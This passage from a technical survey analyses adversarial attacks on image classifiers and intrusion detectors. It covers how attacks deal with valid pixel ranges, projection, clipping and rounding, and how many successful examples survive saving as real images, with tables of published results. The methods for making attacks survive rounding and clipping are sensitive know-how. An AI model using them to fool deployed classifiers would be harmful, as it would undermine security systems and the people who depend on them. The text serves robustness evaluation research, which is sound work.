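An attack can also let values leave the range but charge for it. *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* minimises

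λ₁ · loss + λ₂‖x′ − x‖₂² + λ₃ · BR + λ₄ · TV,

where BR is the average overshoot and TV measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. The loss here measures the distance from the label that the attacker wants.

BR has no effect until a pixel leaves the range. It then pulls the pixel back with a constant force of λ₃/n, where n is the number of pixels. If the other terms push outwards harder than that, the pixel keeps moving away. Raising λ₃ fixes this for one image, but may not be enough for another with a steeper loss. A squared penalty would pull harder as the overshoot grows, but the pixel would still settle outside the range, where the penalty's pull balances the push from the other terms.

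The attack also stops as soon as the label changes, which may be just after a pixel has left the valid range. The paper acknowledges that the penalty does not guarantee legal images and adds a clamp, which does. The penalty reduces how much the clamp has to remove.

### Projecting onto the budget and the box together

With a fixed budget ε, the altered image must lie both in the box and within ε of the original. The set of points within ε of the original is called a ball, whatever its shape. Projection moves the attack's proposed point z to the nearest point in both the ball and the box, using Euclidean distance even when another norm measures the budget.

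For an L∞ budget, the ball is itself a box, so each value has one combined interval:

max(lᵢ, xᵢ − ε) ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ min(uᵢ, xᵢ + ε).

Clipping each zᵢ to the interval allowed by both the budget and the valid range gives the exact projection. For example, a pixel at 0.98 with a budget of 8/255 may take values from 0.949 to 1. Clipping to the budget and the valid range separately gives the same result in either order.

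An L2 budget ties the values together, because a larger change to one leaves less for the others. The projection is

x′ = clip(x + (z − x)/(1 + λ)),

with a single number λ ≥ 0 to find. It comes from minimising ½‖x′ − z‖² + (λ/2)‖x′ − x‖² over the box. Each value can be handled alone. Without bounds its best position is xᵢ + (zᵢ − xᵢ)/(1 + λ), and with bounds it is the nearest legal value to that. If clip(z) already lies within ε of x, then λ is 0. Otherwise the perturbation shrinks steadily as λ grows, so repeatedly halving an interval finds the λ at which its length is exactly ε.

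Substituting η = 1/(1 + λ) turns this into the clipping-aware rescaling problem, with z − x as the perturbation, so the sorting algorithm described above also gives the exact L2 projection.

Many attacks take a shortcut and apply the two constraints one after the other. Suppose x = (0.9, 0.1), z = (1.5, 0.9) and ε = 0.5:

| Method | Result | Length of perturbation | Distance from z |
|---|---|---|---|
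| Ball first, then box | (1, 0.5) | 0.412 | 0.640 |
| Box first, then ball | (0.962, 0.596) | 0.5 | 0.618 |
| Joint projection (λ = 0.633) | (1, 0.590) | 0.5 | 0.588 |

All three results are allowed. The second operation only moves values towards the original image, so it can't undo the first. Neither shortcut finds the nearest point, though, and applying the ball limit first leaves part of the budget unused, because the first pixel is assigned a share that clipping then removes.

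These formulas assume that every value has the same scale, but normalised colour channels can have different scales. It is easier to run the attack on the 0 to 1 scale and make normalisation the model's first operation. The formulas also assume that each value's bounds don't depend on the other values, so data with linked features need other methods.

### Why L1 is harder

The best unconstrained L1 step, with the whole budget on one value, meets the box almost immediately. Take the three pixels from before (0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, with gradients 5, 4 and 3) and an L1 budget of 0.6:

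| Step | Changes | Budget used | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the box | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 3.0 (illegal) |
| The same step, clipped | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Box-aware step | 0.1, 0.5, 0 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

In the example, clipping wastes five sixths of the budget. *Mind the box* proves that the best legal step changes the values in order of gradient size, largest first, and moves each as far as its bound allows until the budget runs out. In the same example, this step recovers most of the rise in loss predicted for the illegal step.

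The rule also determines how many values a good L1 step should change. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, a step with the paper's budget of 12 changes about 25 values on average.

The projection has the same difficulty. For an L1 ball alone, the exact projection subtracts one number λ from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than λ to zero. With the box included, each change becomes

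min(max(|zᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, 0), rᵢ),

where rᵢ is again the room before the bound. The paper finds λ by sorting, in about the time that the ordinary L1 projection takes.

Suppose the attack proposes changes of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the three pixels. If it projects onto the ball first, it subtracts λ = 0.2 from each change, leaving 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1, so the attack uses only 0.4 of its 0.6 budget, for an estimated rise in loss of 1.6. The joint projection accounts for the first pixel's limit when setting λ, so λ is only 0.1 and the changes are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. These use the full budget, for an estimated rise in loss of 2.3.

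*Mind the box* proves that the shortcut never gives a larger L1 perturbation than the joint projection, and under mild conditions gives a smaller one. Attacks that use the shortcut therefore have trouble reaching the outer parts of the allowed set. In the paper's simulations, the shortcut produced points far inside the L1 ball when an attack changed fewer than about 50 values per step. SLIDE, an L1 attack from 2019, changes 31 of CIFAR10's 3,072 values per step.

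The paper's own attack, APGD, uses the joint projection but not the ranked step, because changing about 25 values at a time would make slow progress in the usual 100 steps. It starts by changing a fifth of all values at each step, then repeatedly reduces this to two thirds of the number changed in the best example so far. A stronger version uses triple the budget for the first 30% of its steps, double for the next 30% and the actual budget for the last 40%, staying in the box throughout.

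With 100 steps on CIFAR10, this version reduced accuracy further than SLIDE did on 11 of 12 models. For example, a model trained against L2 attacks kept 35.1% accuracy under SLIDE and 30.2% under APGD, and one trained against L∞ attacks kept 19.7% and 13.1%, respectively. Respecting the box explains only part of this gain, because APGD also adapts its step size and the number of values it changes. Changing only the projection improved nearly every attack, but it improved the older ones only slightly.

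The same caution applies to the paper's finding that earlier work overestimated L1 robustness. One defence had a published accuracy of 59.6% under attack, which the paper's full set of attacks reduced to 7.6%. But SLIDE with ten restarts had already reduced it to 13.9%, so most of that overestimate came from a weak original evaluation rather than the treatment of the box.

The box had a clearer effect on Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and needs no gradients. The L2 and L∞ versions create a perturbation that uses the full budget and then clip it. This approach performed poorly for L1, according to the paper. The paper's L1 version instead makes each candidate change three times larger and then applies the joint projection.

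### Do L1 attacks need large changes to single values?

An attacker can also limit how far any one value moves. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) combines such a cap, c, with the L1 budget and the valid range. The projection keeps the same form, but each value can now move by at most the smaller of c and the distance to its bound. In the three-pixel example, a cap of 0.3 changes the best step from (0.1, 0.5, 0) to (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and lowers the estimated rise in loss from 2.5 to 2.3. The attack weakens only slightly because the third pixel's gradient is nearly as large as the second's.

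The experiments show a similar pattern in real models. Shirian and colleagues ran APGD, SLIDE and FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, with caps of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 grey levels. They used ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR10 and on CIFAR100, a similar set with 100 classes, and ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The main L1 budgets were 4 for the small images and 20 for ImageNet. For each combination of model and attack, they report the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. A selection:

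| Data and model | Attack | Cap (grey levels) | Success, uncapped | Success, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | APGD | 16 | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32 | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR100, WideResNet-28-10 | FMN | 2 | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | APGD | 4 | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | APGD | 4 | 63.5% | 67.3% |

In all 18 combinations, a cap of 32 grey levels or less met the 95% standard. The median combination kept 97% of its success while its largest single change fell by 80%. The cap reduced the largest change even when the total change was the same. When Shirian and colleagues gave uncapped APGD the same total change on the same ImageNet pictures, its largest single change was typically 0.457, compared with 0.016 with the cap.

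A cap makes overshoot smaller and rarer, but it doesn't replace the box constraint, because a white pixel can still leave the range. The study therefore checks each result and counts it as a success only if it changes the label and satisfies the budget, the cap and the range from 0 to 1. This check doesn't require pixel values to be whole grey levels. Separate tests of the projection code on random inputs required its output to satisfy all three constraints, and required points that already satisfied them to come back unchanged.

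Shirian and colleagues measured how much worse an attack performs when a constraint is applied only at the end. On 4,750 CIFAR10 images, they compared running the attack with a 16-level cap throughout to running it uncapped and then trimming the result.

| Attack | Trimmed at the end | Constrained throughout |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN | 3.8% | 91.9% |

Trimming probably weakens FMN more because FMN stops just after the label changes, so almost any trimming changes the label back. The experiment trims to the cap, and the uncapped attacks already stayed within the valid range. Clipping only to that range would usually remove less, so these figures don't measure the effect of clipping for legality. They do show how much an attack can recover when it can move the lost change to other pixels.

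The 95% figures are less reliable than they look because they depend on how strong the uncapped attack is. On ViT-B/16, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap but on 78.8% with a cap of 32 levels. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack had missed some adversarial examples. Measured against 78.8%, the 4-level cap keeps 85% of the success rather than the reported 106%. On ResNet-50, the attack with a 64-level cap also succeeded more often than the uncapped one, but the gap shrank from 4 percentage points to 2 when each attack got five runs. SLIDE's uncapped version uses its original projection, while its capped versions use the exact one, so the better projection may explain some of SLIDE's apparent tolerance for caps.

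Results varied among models trained to resist attacks. The smallest cap that kept 95% of APGD's success was 32 levels for the L1-trained model from *Mind the box* and 64 levels for a model trained against several norms. On two XCiT transformers trained against L∞ attacks, APGD did not keep 95% of its success under any cap. SLIDE did so with a 4-level cap on the ImageNet version, but even without a cap it succeeded on only 6.0% of images there, compared with 20.8% for APGD.

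## How many successful attacks survive when the result must be a real image?

An experimenter turns an attack's output into an image file by clipping every value to the valid range and rounding it to a whole grey level. Either operation can undo the attack. The survival rate is the share of successful examples that still fool the model afterwards.

The survival rate can be much higher than the legality rate. If an attack makes one white pixel in every picture slightly too bright, its legality rate is 0%, but its survival rate is close to 100% because clipping that pixel will rarely change the label.

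Most of the direct measurements date from 2016 to 2019 and used classifiers that have since been replaced. The exact rates are out of date, but the measurements still show which kinds of attack easily fail when the result must be a real image.

### Clipping a sparse attack

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) shows that clipping makes one attack, L1-DeepFool, almost completely ineffective. DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current image, moves to the point where the label should change, and repeats until it does. L1-DeepFool makes each move as small as possible in the L1 norm, so each move changes only the input value with the most influence.

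On VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, L1-DeepFool changed the label of almost every image while altering an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 in a 224 by 224 image. After clipping pixel values to the range 0 to 255, only 13% of the images still had a changed label. Clipping inside the attack's loop didn't improve the result.

The three pixels from the previous section (0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, with gradients 5, 4 and 3) show what probably goes wrong. Suppose the label changes once the score has risen by 2. L1-DeepFool picks the first pixel and raises it by 0.4, to 1.3. Clipping returns the pixel to 1, so the score rises by only 0.5. If the attack runs again from there, it raises the same pixel by another 0.3, and clipping removes the whole increase. The image no longer changes, so every later attempt fails the same way.

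SparseFool, which Modas and colleagues propose instead, stops changing a pixel once it reaches its bound. In the example, it then raises the second pixel by 0.375, to 0.875, which supplies the missing 1.5. For a real network, SparseFool first runs the L2 version of DeepFool to find a nearby point where the label changes. It then takes the gradients there, solves the linear problem as above, and repeats these steps until the label changes.

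They tested it on 4,000 ImageNet images. As a control, they set about as many randomly chosen values to 0 or 255.

| Classifier | Label changed by SparseFool | Median share of pixels altered | Label changed by random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 0.18% | 18.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 100% | 0.23% | 13.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 100% | 0.29% | 14.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 100% | 0.14% | 9.6% |

On VGG-16, staying in range therefore required changing more pixels (about 90 instead of 19, though the first figure is a median and the second a mean) but did not lower the success rate. The clipped L1-DeepFool images succeeded 13% of the time, less often than the random control, which altered more pixels.

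On MNIST, SparseFool changed the label of 99.93% of the digits, altering a median of about 13 pixels. Shamir and colleagues needed 11 pixels and could choose the new label, which is harder, but they don't report checking that the altered pixels stayed within the valid range.

Modas and colleagues also limited how far each value could move from its original, in a test on 100 ImageNet images with ResNet-101. The attack succeeded on every image at every limit they tried. Raising the limit above about 25 grey levels hardly reduced the number of pixels the attack had to change.

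They expect clipping to matter little for L2 and L∞ attacks, which make small changes to almost every pixel, but give no figures for this.

### From one illegal pixel to several legal ones

In Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's single-pixel experiments, almost 80% of the CIFAR10 pixels they tried changed the label, but the experiments allowed values far outside the valid range. They tried replacement values p of 1, 5, 10 and 100 in normalised units. With the ImageNet means and standard deviations, a red value of 1 decodes to grey level 182, 5 to about 416, and 100 to almost 6,000. CIFAR10 has its own means and standard deviations, but 100 would be out of range with any ordinary ones.

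Some changes with p = 1 worked, causing a car to be classified as a "truck" and a cat as a "dog". On ImageNet, the attack changed 50 random pixels at a time and used larger values of p.

Their second attack keeps the final image in range and chooses pixels more carefully. In each round, it tries changing a set of candidate pixels and picks the five that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct label. It multiplies those five values by 1.5 and wraps any result outside the range around to the other end. For example, if the range runs from −2 to 2, 1.6 becomes 2.4, which wraps to −1.6. The candidates for the next round are pixels near those five, and the attack stops after at most 150 rounds.

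The paper reports error rates over all test images, including those the model already got wrong. The fourth column below excludes those images, assuming they stay wrong under attack.

| Data and network | Error before | Error under attack | Correct images turned into errors | Average pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Network-in-Network | 0.3% | 91.4% | 91% | 18 |
| CIFAR10, Network-in-Network | 11.7% | 97.6% | 97% | 38 |
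| STL10, Network-in-Network | 29.8% | 58.2% | 40% | 111 |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 58.3% | 93.6% | 85% | 216 |
| ImageNet, VGG with 19 layers | 46.4% | 72.1% | 48% | 276 |

On CIFAR10, changing a single random pixel was usually enough to fool the network when the pixel could take any value. The attack that kept pixels within the valid range changed 38 carefully chosen pixels and still fooled the network on nearly every image. This in-range attack was much less successful on STL10, whose images are 96 by 96 pixels, and on the 19-layer network.

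The final images are legal, but the search for them isn't confined to legal images. To test a candidate pixel, the attack sets it to p or −p, and the paper places no explicit limit on p. Someone who can only upload image files couldn't run those tests, so the success rates apply to an attacker who can feed numbers directly into the network.

### Losses from rounding

To find out how much rounding matters, Bu and colleagues analysed 35 published methods theoretically and ran 20 publicly available tools. One of the 35 methods, BIM (the basic iterative method), changes pixels by whole grey levels. The other 34 search among real numbers, and only five of those take rounding into account.

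For the ImageNet tests, they used 100 pictures from 100 different classes. They ran each tool with its default settings and, where the tool allowed it, asked for a particular wrong label. A selection of the results:

| Attack | Model | Success before rounding | Success after rounding | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Inception-v3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GenAttack | Inception-v3 | 100% | 91% | 91% |
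| L-BFGS | Inception-v3 | 100% | 77% | 77% |
| NES-PGD | Inception-v3 | 100% | 53% | 53% |
| Boundary attack | VGG19 | 100% | 28% | 28% |
| DeepFool | ResNet34 | 100% | 23% | 23% |
| Bandits | Inception-v3 | 94% | 11% | 12% |
| ZOO | Inception-v3 | 58% | 6% | 10% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | Inception-v3 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Fourteen of the 20 tools lost some of their successes to rounding, and eight of them lost more than half. The other six lost none. These rates are rough because only 100 images were used. If 10 of 100 attacks survive, that is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 17%.

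The model may still be wrong about an image after the attack on it has failed. If the attacker wanted a picture of a dog to be labeled "ostrich" and the model labels the rounded image "goose", the attack counts as a failure even though the label is wrong. In a later test of Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack on Inception-v3, 68% of examples survived when any wrong label counted as a success, compared with 24% when only the target label did.

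Some DeepFool attacks may fail because of clipping as well as rounding. DeepFool doesn't enforce the valid range, so converting its output to an image file can clip values. When Bu and colleagues made DeepFool's perturbations larger, the mean squared change nearly tripled, but success after rounding rose only from 23% to 24%. If rounding were the only cause, the larger perturbations should have helped more.

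Carlini and Wagner round every image before they count it, and if rounding spoils an example, they can repair it with a further search. The 10% for their attack comes from running it without that repair, so it doesn't apply to the success rates in their own paper.

Rounding is especially likely to undo attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. It undid none of BIM's successes in the attack's original form. The version in Foolbox, an attack library, adds a search, on by default, between the original and altered images for the point where the label changes. With that search on, rounding undid 90% of BIM's successes.

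### Why rounding undoes so many examples

Take a CIFAR10 image with 3,072 values, and let the score gap be the wrong label's score minus the correct label's. The attack has succeeded if the gap is positive. Rounding moves each value by up to half a grey level. If every error in that interval is equally likely, its standard deviation is 1/(255√12), or about 0.00113 on the 0 to 1 scale. Suppose the gap's gradient has a root-mean-square size of 0.05 per value and the errors are independent. The gap then typically shifts by

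√3072 × 0.05 × 0.00113 ≈ 0.003.

Treating the total shift as normally distributed gives the chance that rounding makes the gap negative:

| Score gap before rounding | Chance that rounding undoes the attack |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% |
| 0.003 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.07% |

An attack that minimizes the perturbation ends with a tiny gap, so many of its examples stop working after rounding. If the attack continued until the gap reached 0.01, nearly all of them would still work.

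Random errors of this kind can't fully explain a survival rate of 10%, though. They widen the gap as often as they narrow it, so a wrong label should still score higher than the correct one in at least half of the examples. Attacks that need a particular label can lose more, because that label must also score higher than all the others.

Rounding affects small changes more systematically, because it erases any change of less than half a grey level. Suppose every gradient in the example has size 0.05 and the attack moves each value by 0.3 grey levels in the direction that helps. Together these changes raise the gap by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.3/255, or about 0.18. Rounding removes this whole increase, which is about 60 times the typical random shift.

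The perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack in the ImageNet test were about this small. Their root-mean-square size was 0.3 grey levels, if Bu and colleagues measured them on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. The attack has a confidence setting that makes it continue until the target label leads by a chosen margin. Raising this setting doubled the root-mean-square size to 0.6 grey levels and increased the share of attacks that survived from 10% to 99%.

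An attack that stops at its first success can still fail after rounding, even when its perturbations are larger. On MNIST, the same attack's typical change was about 17 grey levels, but only 23% of its examples survived rounding without repair.

### Attacks that allow for rounding

Carlini and Wagner's repair starts from the rounded image and changes one pixel at a time to another whole number until the attack works again. When Bu and colleagues applied it to MNIST, success after rounding rose from 23% to 99.7%, and the perturbations hardly grew. The repair relies heavily on the model's gradients, so it is hard to add to black-box attacks, where the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

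*DMS* (2024) changes the rounding so that fractional values go up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. A change of 0.3 grey levels that helps the attack then becomes a full level instead of disappearing. This can't break an L∞ budget that is a whole number of grey levels, because the furthest allowed value is then also a whole number, but it can break an L1 or L2 budget because many of the changes grow.

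An attack can also round pixel values during the search. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) defines adversarial examples as images whose pixel values an image file can store exactly. It describes DDN, an L2 attack, as rounding at the end of each iteration, so that each new step starts from such an image.

Using steps of a whole number of grey levels can also prevent rounding losses. The fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3 moves each value by 76.5 grey levels, and reducing ε to 76/255, or 76 grey levels, removed its few rounding losses on MNIST. For NES-PGD, which estimates gradients by querying the model many times, whole-level steps with a perturbation limit of 10 grey levels raised success after rounding from 47% to 73%, but increased the average number of queries from about 16,000 to 215,000.

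Bu and colleagues designed DFA, a black-box attack that uses only whole-number pixel values. It starts with five random perturbations whose values are whole numbers within the budget, clips the resulting images to the range from 0 to 255, and scores each image by how close the model is to a wrong answer. It then takes one of the two best perturbations, uses the worse ones to narrow the interval for a few randomly chosen values, and draws new values from those intervals. It repeats this cycle until the model gives a wrong answer.

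They compared DFA with other attacks on Inception-v3, using the same 100 ImageNet pictures:

| Attack | Any wrong label: before rounding | After | Chosen label: before rounding | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | 99% | 99% | 96% | 96% |
| GenAttack | 100% | 93% | 100% | 84% |
| NES-PGD | 100% | 77% | 100% | 47% |
| AutoZOOM | 100% | 57% | 95% | 43% |
| ZOO | 89% | 5% | 69% | 5% |
| BIM (uses gradients) | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

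DFA and BIM limited each change to 10 grey levels and succeeded on almost every picture, so requiring whole-number pixel values did not seriously hinder attacks on this model. DFA needed about 4,700 queries on average to produce any wrong label and 12,700 to produce a chosen one, similar to the counts for GenAttack and NES-PGD.

The comparison slightly favors DFA. DFA tests whole-number images as it runs and stops only when one of them works, while the other black-box tools can stop at an image that no longer works after rounding. Those tools would probably score higher if they rounded each candidate before testing it and kept searching after a failure.

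### Recent measurements

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 compare attack success before and after clipping or saving as 8-bit images. The closest is an experiment by Shirian and colleagues, which trimmed each change to a maximum size rather than trimming the image to the valid range. About 49% of APGD's successes survived the trimming, but only 4% of FMN's did.

In the same recent study, AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, stayed in range from the start and fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 on 98.5% of 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR10 images with an L1 budget of 4. The attacked images may contain fractional grey levels, but a vision-language study discussed later saved its attacked images in 8-bit form.

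*Dithering Defense* (2026) tests much coarser rounding to protect large pretrained vision models. It reduces each image to a few brightness levels with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which rounds each pixel and passes the rounding error to its neighbours. With 20 levels, spaced about 13 grey values apart, the attack still succeeded. With six levels, dithering only partly disrupted the perturbation, and with three, the model classified all six example images correctly.

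An attack that survives dithering with steps of 13 grey levels could still fail under the 8-bit rounding used to save the file, even though its steps are much smaller. Dithering roughly preserves the average brightness of each small area and plain rounding doesn't, so faint changes spread over many pixels could survive dithering but disappear with rounding.

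## Do legality rates differ between model architectures?

Models with different architectures have different gradients on the same input, so an attack could push more values out of range on one than on another. Few experiments have measured this. The most direct comparison uses network traffic records. The image studies that compare architectures either measured something else or kept every attacked image in range.

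### Valid examples in network intrusion detection

*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) compared four neural networks that label connections in NSL-KDD, a public set of network connection records, as normal or malicious. Each record mixes numbers, such as the connection's duration, with categories, such as its protocol (TCP, UDP or ICMP). Each possible value of a category, such as TCP, has its own column, which holds 1 if the value applies and 0 if it doesn't. The attacks altered only malicious records.

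In this study, an altered record is valid if it could describe a real connection. Its yes-or-no features must be 0 or 1, it must have exactly one protocol, and its service and status flag must be ones that occur with that protocol. For example, SSH runs over TCP, so a record can't combine SSH with UDP. These rules are domain constraints, which restrict more than the range of each value.

The first model was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit takes input from all units of the previous layer, with three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 64 units. Grini and colleagues ran seven attacks on it: FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), BIM, PGD (projected gradient descent), DeepFool, ZOO, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and JSMA, which alters only a few influential features. Up to 80.3% of the examples were invalid, depending on the attack, and Carlini and Wagner's attack had the lowest invalid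 rate. FGSM, BIM and PGD tend to alter every feature, and Grini and colleagues consider them poorly suited to this kind of data. For most attacks, discarding the invalid examples reduced the measured damage by 52.49% to 99.84%.

The other three models were a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the input, and two networks that add an LSTM, a component that reads its input in sequence. Most attacks, including FGSM, BIM and PGD, produced a higher share of valid examples against the MLP than against these models. FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool produced no valid examples against the CNN. The 80.3% figure therefore seems to apply only to the MLP.

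Grini and colleagues suggest that complex models resist constrained attacks better because their decision boundaries are more intricate, but their experiment doesn't test this. The attacks ignored the constraints while searching, and a filter discarded the invalid results afterwards, so the attacks may have missed many valid examples against the CNN.

### How the filter could create the difference

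According to the paper's text, the filter rounds yes-or-no features to the nearest whole number, so 0.97 becomes 1. Under that rule, an attack that moved each feature by less than 0.5 could never break a constraint on those features, and nearly all FGSM examples would be valid unless the budget was very large. The paper doesn't state the budgets. Its printed algorithm instead casts the values to integers, which in many programming languages drops the decimals, so 0.97 becomes 0.

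Suppose the code drops the decimals and the attack clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. A column that holds 1 then stays at 1 if the attack pushes it up and becomes 0 if the attack pushes it down. A record remains valid only if the attack doesn't push down the columns that hold 1 for its protocol, service and flag. If the three directions were independent and each equally likely to be up or down, one record in eight would remain valid.

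The directions are unlikely to be independent from record to record, though. In a nearly linear model, each column's gradient has the same sign for every record, so all records that share a protocol, service and flag would pass or fail together. One trained CNN could then give no valid examples while another of the same design gave many. Grini and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so their result could describe one network rather than CNNs in general.

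A record counted as valid could still be illegal, because the printed algorithm doesn't check the range of continuous features. For example, a record with a negative duration could pass. The printed algorithm also shows only the rules for TCP records.

### Attacks transferred from the MLP

Grini and colleagues used the MLP to craft attacks on seven other classifiers because it gave the most valid examples. The table shows the damage before and after filtering for three of the attacks. The paper calls this percentage "severity" but doesn't define it.

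| Attacked classifier | JSMA | Carlini and Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.32 → 25.55 | 35.84 → 25.55 | 53.80 → 1.70 |
| Decision tree | 36.99 → 23.29 | 32.83 → 23.29 | 37.96 → 2.35 |
| Random forest | 41.61 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 | 48.03 → 4.27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.39 → 44.13 | 35.29 → 25.75 | 38.42 → 0.85 |
| CNN | 23.83 → 9.98 | 8.53 → 1.92 | 54.38 → 0.16 |
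| CNN with LSTM | 25.84 → 7.84 | 10.14 → 0.53 | 53.80 → 0.16 |
| CNN with two-way LSTM | 23.05 → 5.14 | 10.53 → 0.44 | 37.92 → 0.16 |

JSMA's severity against the nearest-neighbour classifier rose after filtering. Removing examples can't increase the number of errors, so severity is probably measured as a share of the remaining examples. If so, valid PGD examples from the MLP almost never fooled the three deep networks, and valid JSMA examples fooled them 5% to 10% of the time.

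In the filtered results, DeepFool, PGD and BIM all gave exactly 1.70 for the support vector machine, 2.35 for the decision tree, 4.27 for the random forest and 0.85 for nearest neighbours. Three different attacks would rarely cause the same errors. The same records may have passed the filter each time, and the classifiers may have mislabelled some of them even before the attack. Testing the classifiers on the unaltered versions of those records would show whether the attacks caused any of these errors.

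### Three image classifiers with different input ranges

An older image study shows how an effect of preprocessing can be mistaken for one of architecture. Lindqvist attacked InceptionV3, whose inputs span 2 units, and VGG19 and ResNet50, whose inputs span 255. The table shows the average largest change to any value under two versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The grey-level figures are arithmetic conversions.

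| | InceptionV3 | VGG19 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attack, model's own units | 0.02 | 2.22 | 1.68 |
| L2 attack, grey levels | about 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| L∞ attack, model's own units | 1.00 | 144.52 | 144.35 |
| L∞ attack, grey levels | 128 | 145 | 144 |
| Values at exactly 0 after the L∞ attack | 66% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The L2 attack needs changes of about the same size in grey levels on VGG19 and InceptionV3. The changes seem about a hundred times larger on VGG19 when they are measured in each model's own units.

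The last row shows a real difference in the images, but that difference also comes from preprocessing. Lindqvist suspects that the attack library clipped the values to the range 0 to 1. For VGG19 and ResNet50, that range is one grey level wide and sits at the average colour, so the attacked pictures came out blank. For InceptionV3, it runs from mid-grey to white, so the dark parts turned mid-grey and the bright parts often survived. As with the wrong clamp described earlier, a legality check would pass all of these pictures.

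The same error would explain Lindqvist's results for FGSM and PGD on VGG19 and ResNet50, where positive values fell by 8 and negative values rose by 8 with a budget of 8. For example, a step of size 2 changes a value of 100 to 98 or 102. Clipping reduces either one to 1, and moving that back to within 8 of the original gives 92. The gradient would hardly affect the result, and the attack would mainly reduce the picture's contrast.

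The largest changes support the same conclusion. When Lindqvist raised FGSM's budget to 160, no value on VGG19 or ResNet50 changed by more than 151.061, which is exactly the distance from 0 to the top of the blue channel's range. With the correct bounds, a black pixel could have risen by the full 160.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Many recent image models are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare them with each other. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) attacked five convolutional networks (three ResNets and two VGGs) and four transformers (two ViTs and two Swins) on four image datasets. They varied p, the exponent in the norm, from 1 to 2. For each combination of model, dataset and norm, they chose the budget that cut accuracy to one third of its normal level.

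They then scored each perturbation on two measures of sparsity, which are high when a few values account for most of the change, and three of smoothness, which are high when the change varies gradually across the image. The best p is the one that maximizes the lowest of the five scores, after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The budgets made all the attacks about equally effective, so the best p doesn't reflect a higher success rate.

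The best p was consistently about 1.3 for convolutional networks. It varied more for transformers but was often between 1.4 and 1.5. Swin-T v2 was an exception, averaging 1.3 after normal training and 1.7 after training on adversarial examples.

A higher p spreads the change over more values. If an attack ignores the valid range, the step that raises the loss fastest for a given Lp budget changes each value in proportion to

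|gᵢ|^(1/(p − 1)),

where gᵢ is the gradient for that value. When one gradient is twice as large as another, the first value moves about 10 times as far at p = 1.3, 4 times as far at p = 1.5 and twice as far at p = 2. Attacks that used the best p for each model would therefore be more concentrated on convolutional networks than on most of the transformers. If they ignored the valid range, they would probably push fewer values out of it on convolutional networks, but some of those values would overshoot further.

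This evidence doesn't measure legality directly. All attacks in the study kept pixel values between 0 and 1. For p above 1, the attack finds the best point within both the budget and the valid range, then moves the current image part way towards it. Every point on the line between two legal images is also legal, so the legality rate is 100% for both kinds of model.

The difference is also hard to attribute to architecture because Duhme and colleagues trained the convolutional networks for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and the transformers for 20, at one-twentieth of the learning rate. The attack algorithm also affected the results. They used one algorithm at p = 1 and another at p = 1.01, and the first changed more pixels on most models even though the two norms are almost the same.

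Shirian and colleagues ran their L1 experiments on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures for ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The tightest cap that kept 95% of the attack's success was 4 grey levels on both models for APGD and 8 on both for SLIDE. For FMN, it was 8 on ResNet-50 and 16 on ViT-B/16. Changing the attack therefore altered the cap at least as much as changing the architecture did, but the tested caps doubled at each step, so smaller differences would not show up.

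### What else changes with the architecture

Models usually differ in more than their architecture, and several of those differences affect legality directly.

Input resolution is one reason legality rates can differ between architectures. InceptionV3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, while ResNet50 takes 224 by 224, or 150,528 values. If each value had a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling outside the valid range, as in the earlier example, about 7% of the InceptionV3 examples would be legal, compared with 22% for ResNet50, even though the chance per value is the same for both models.

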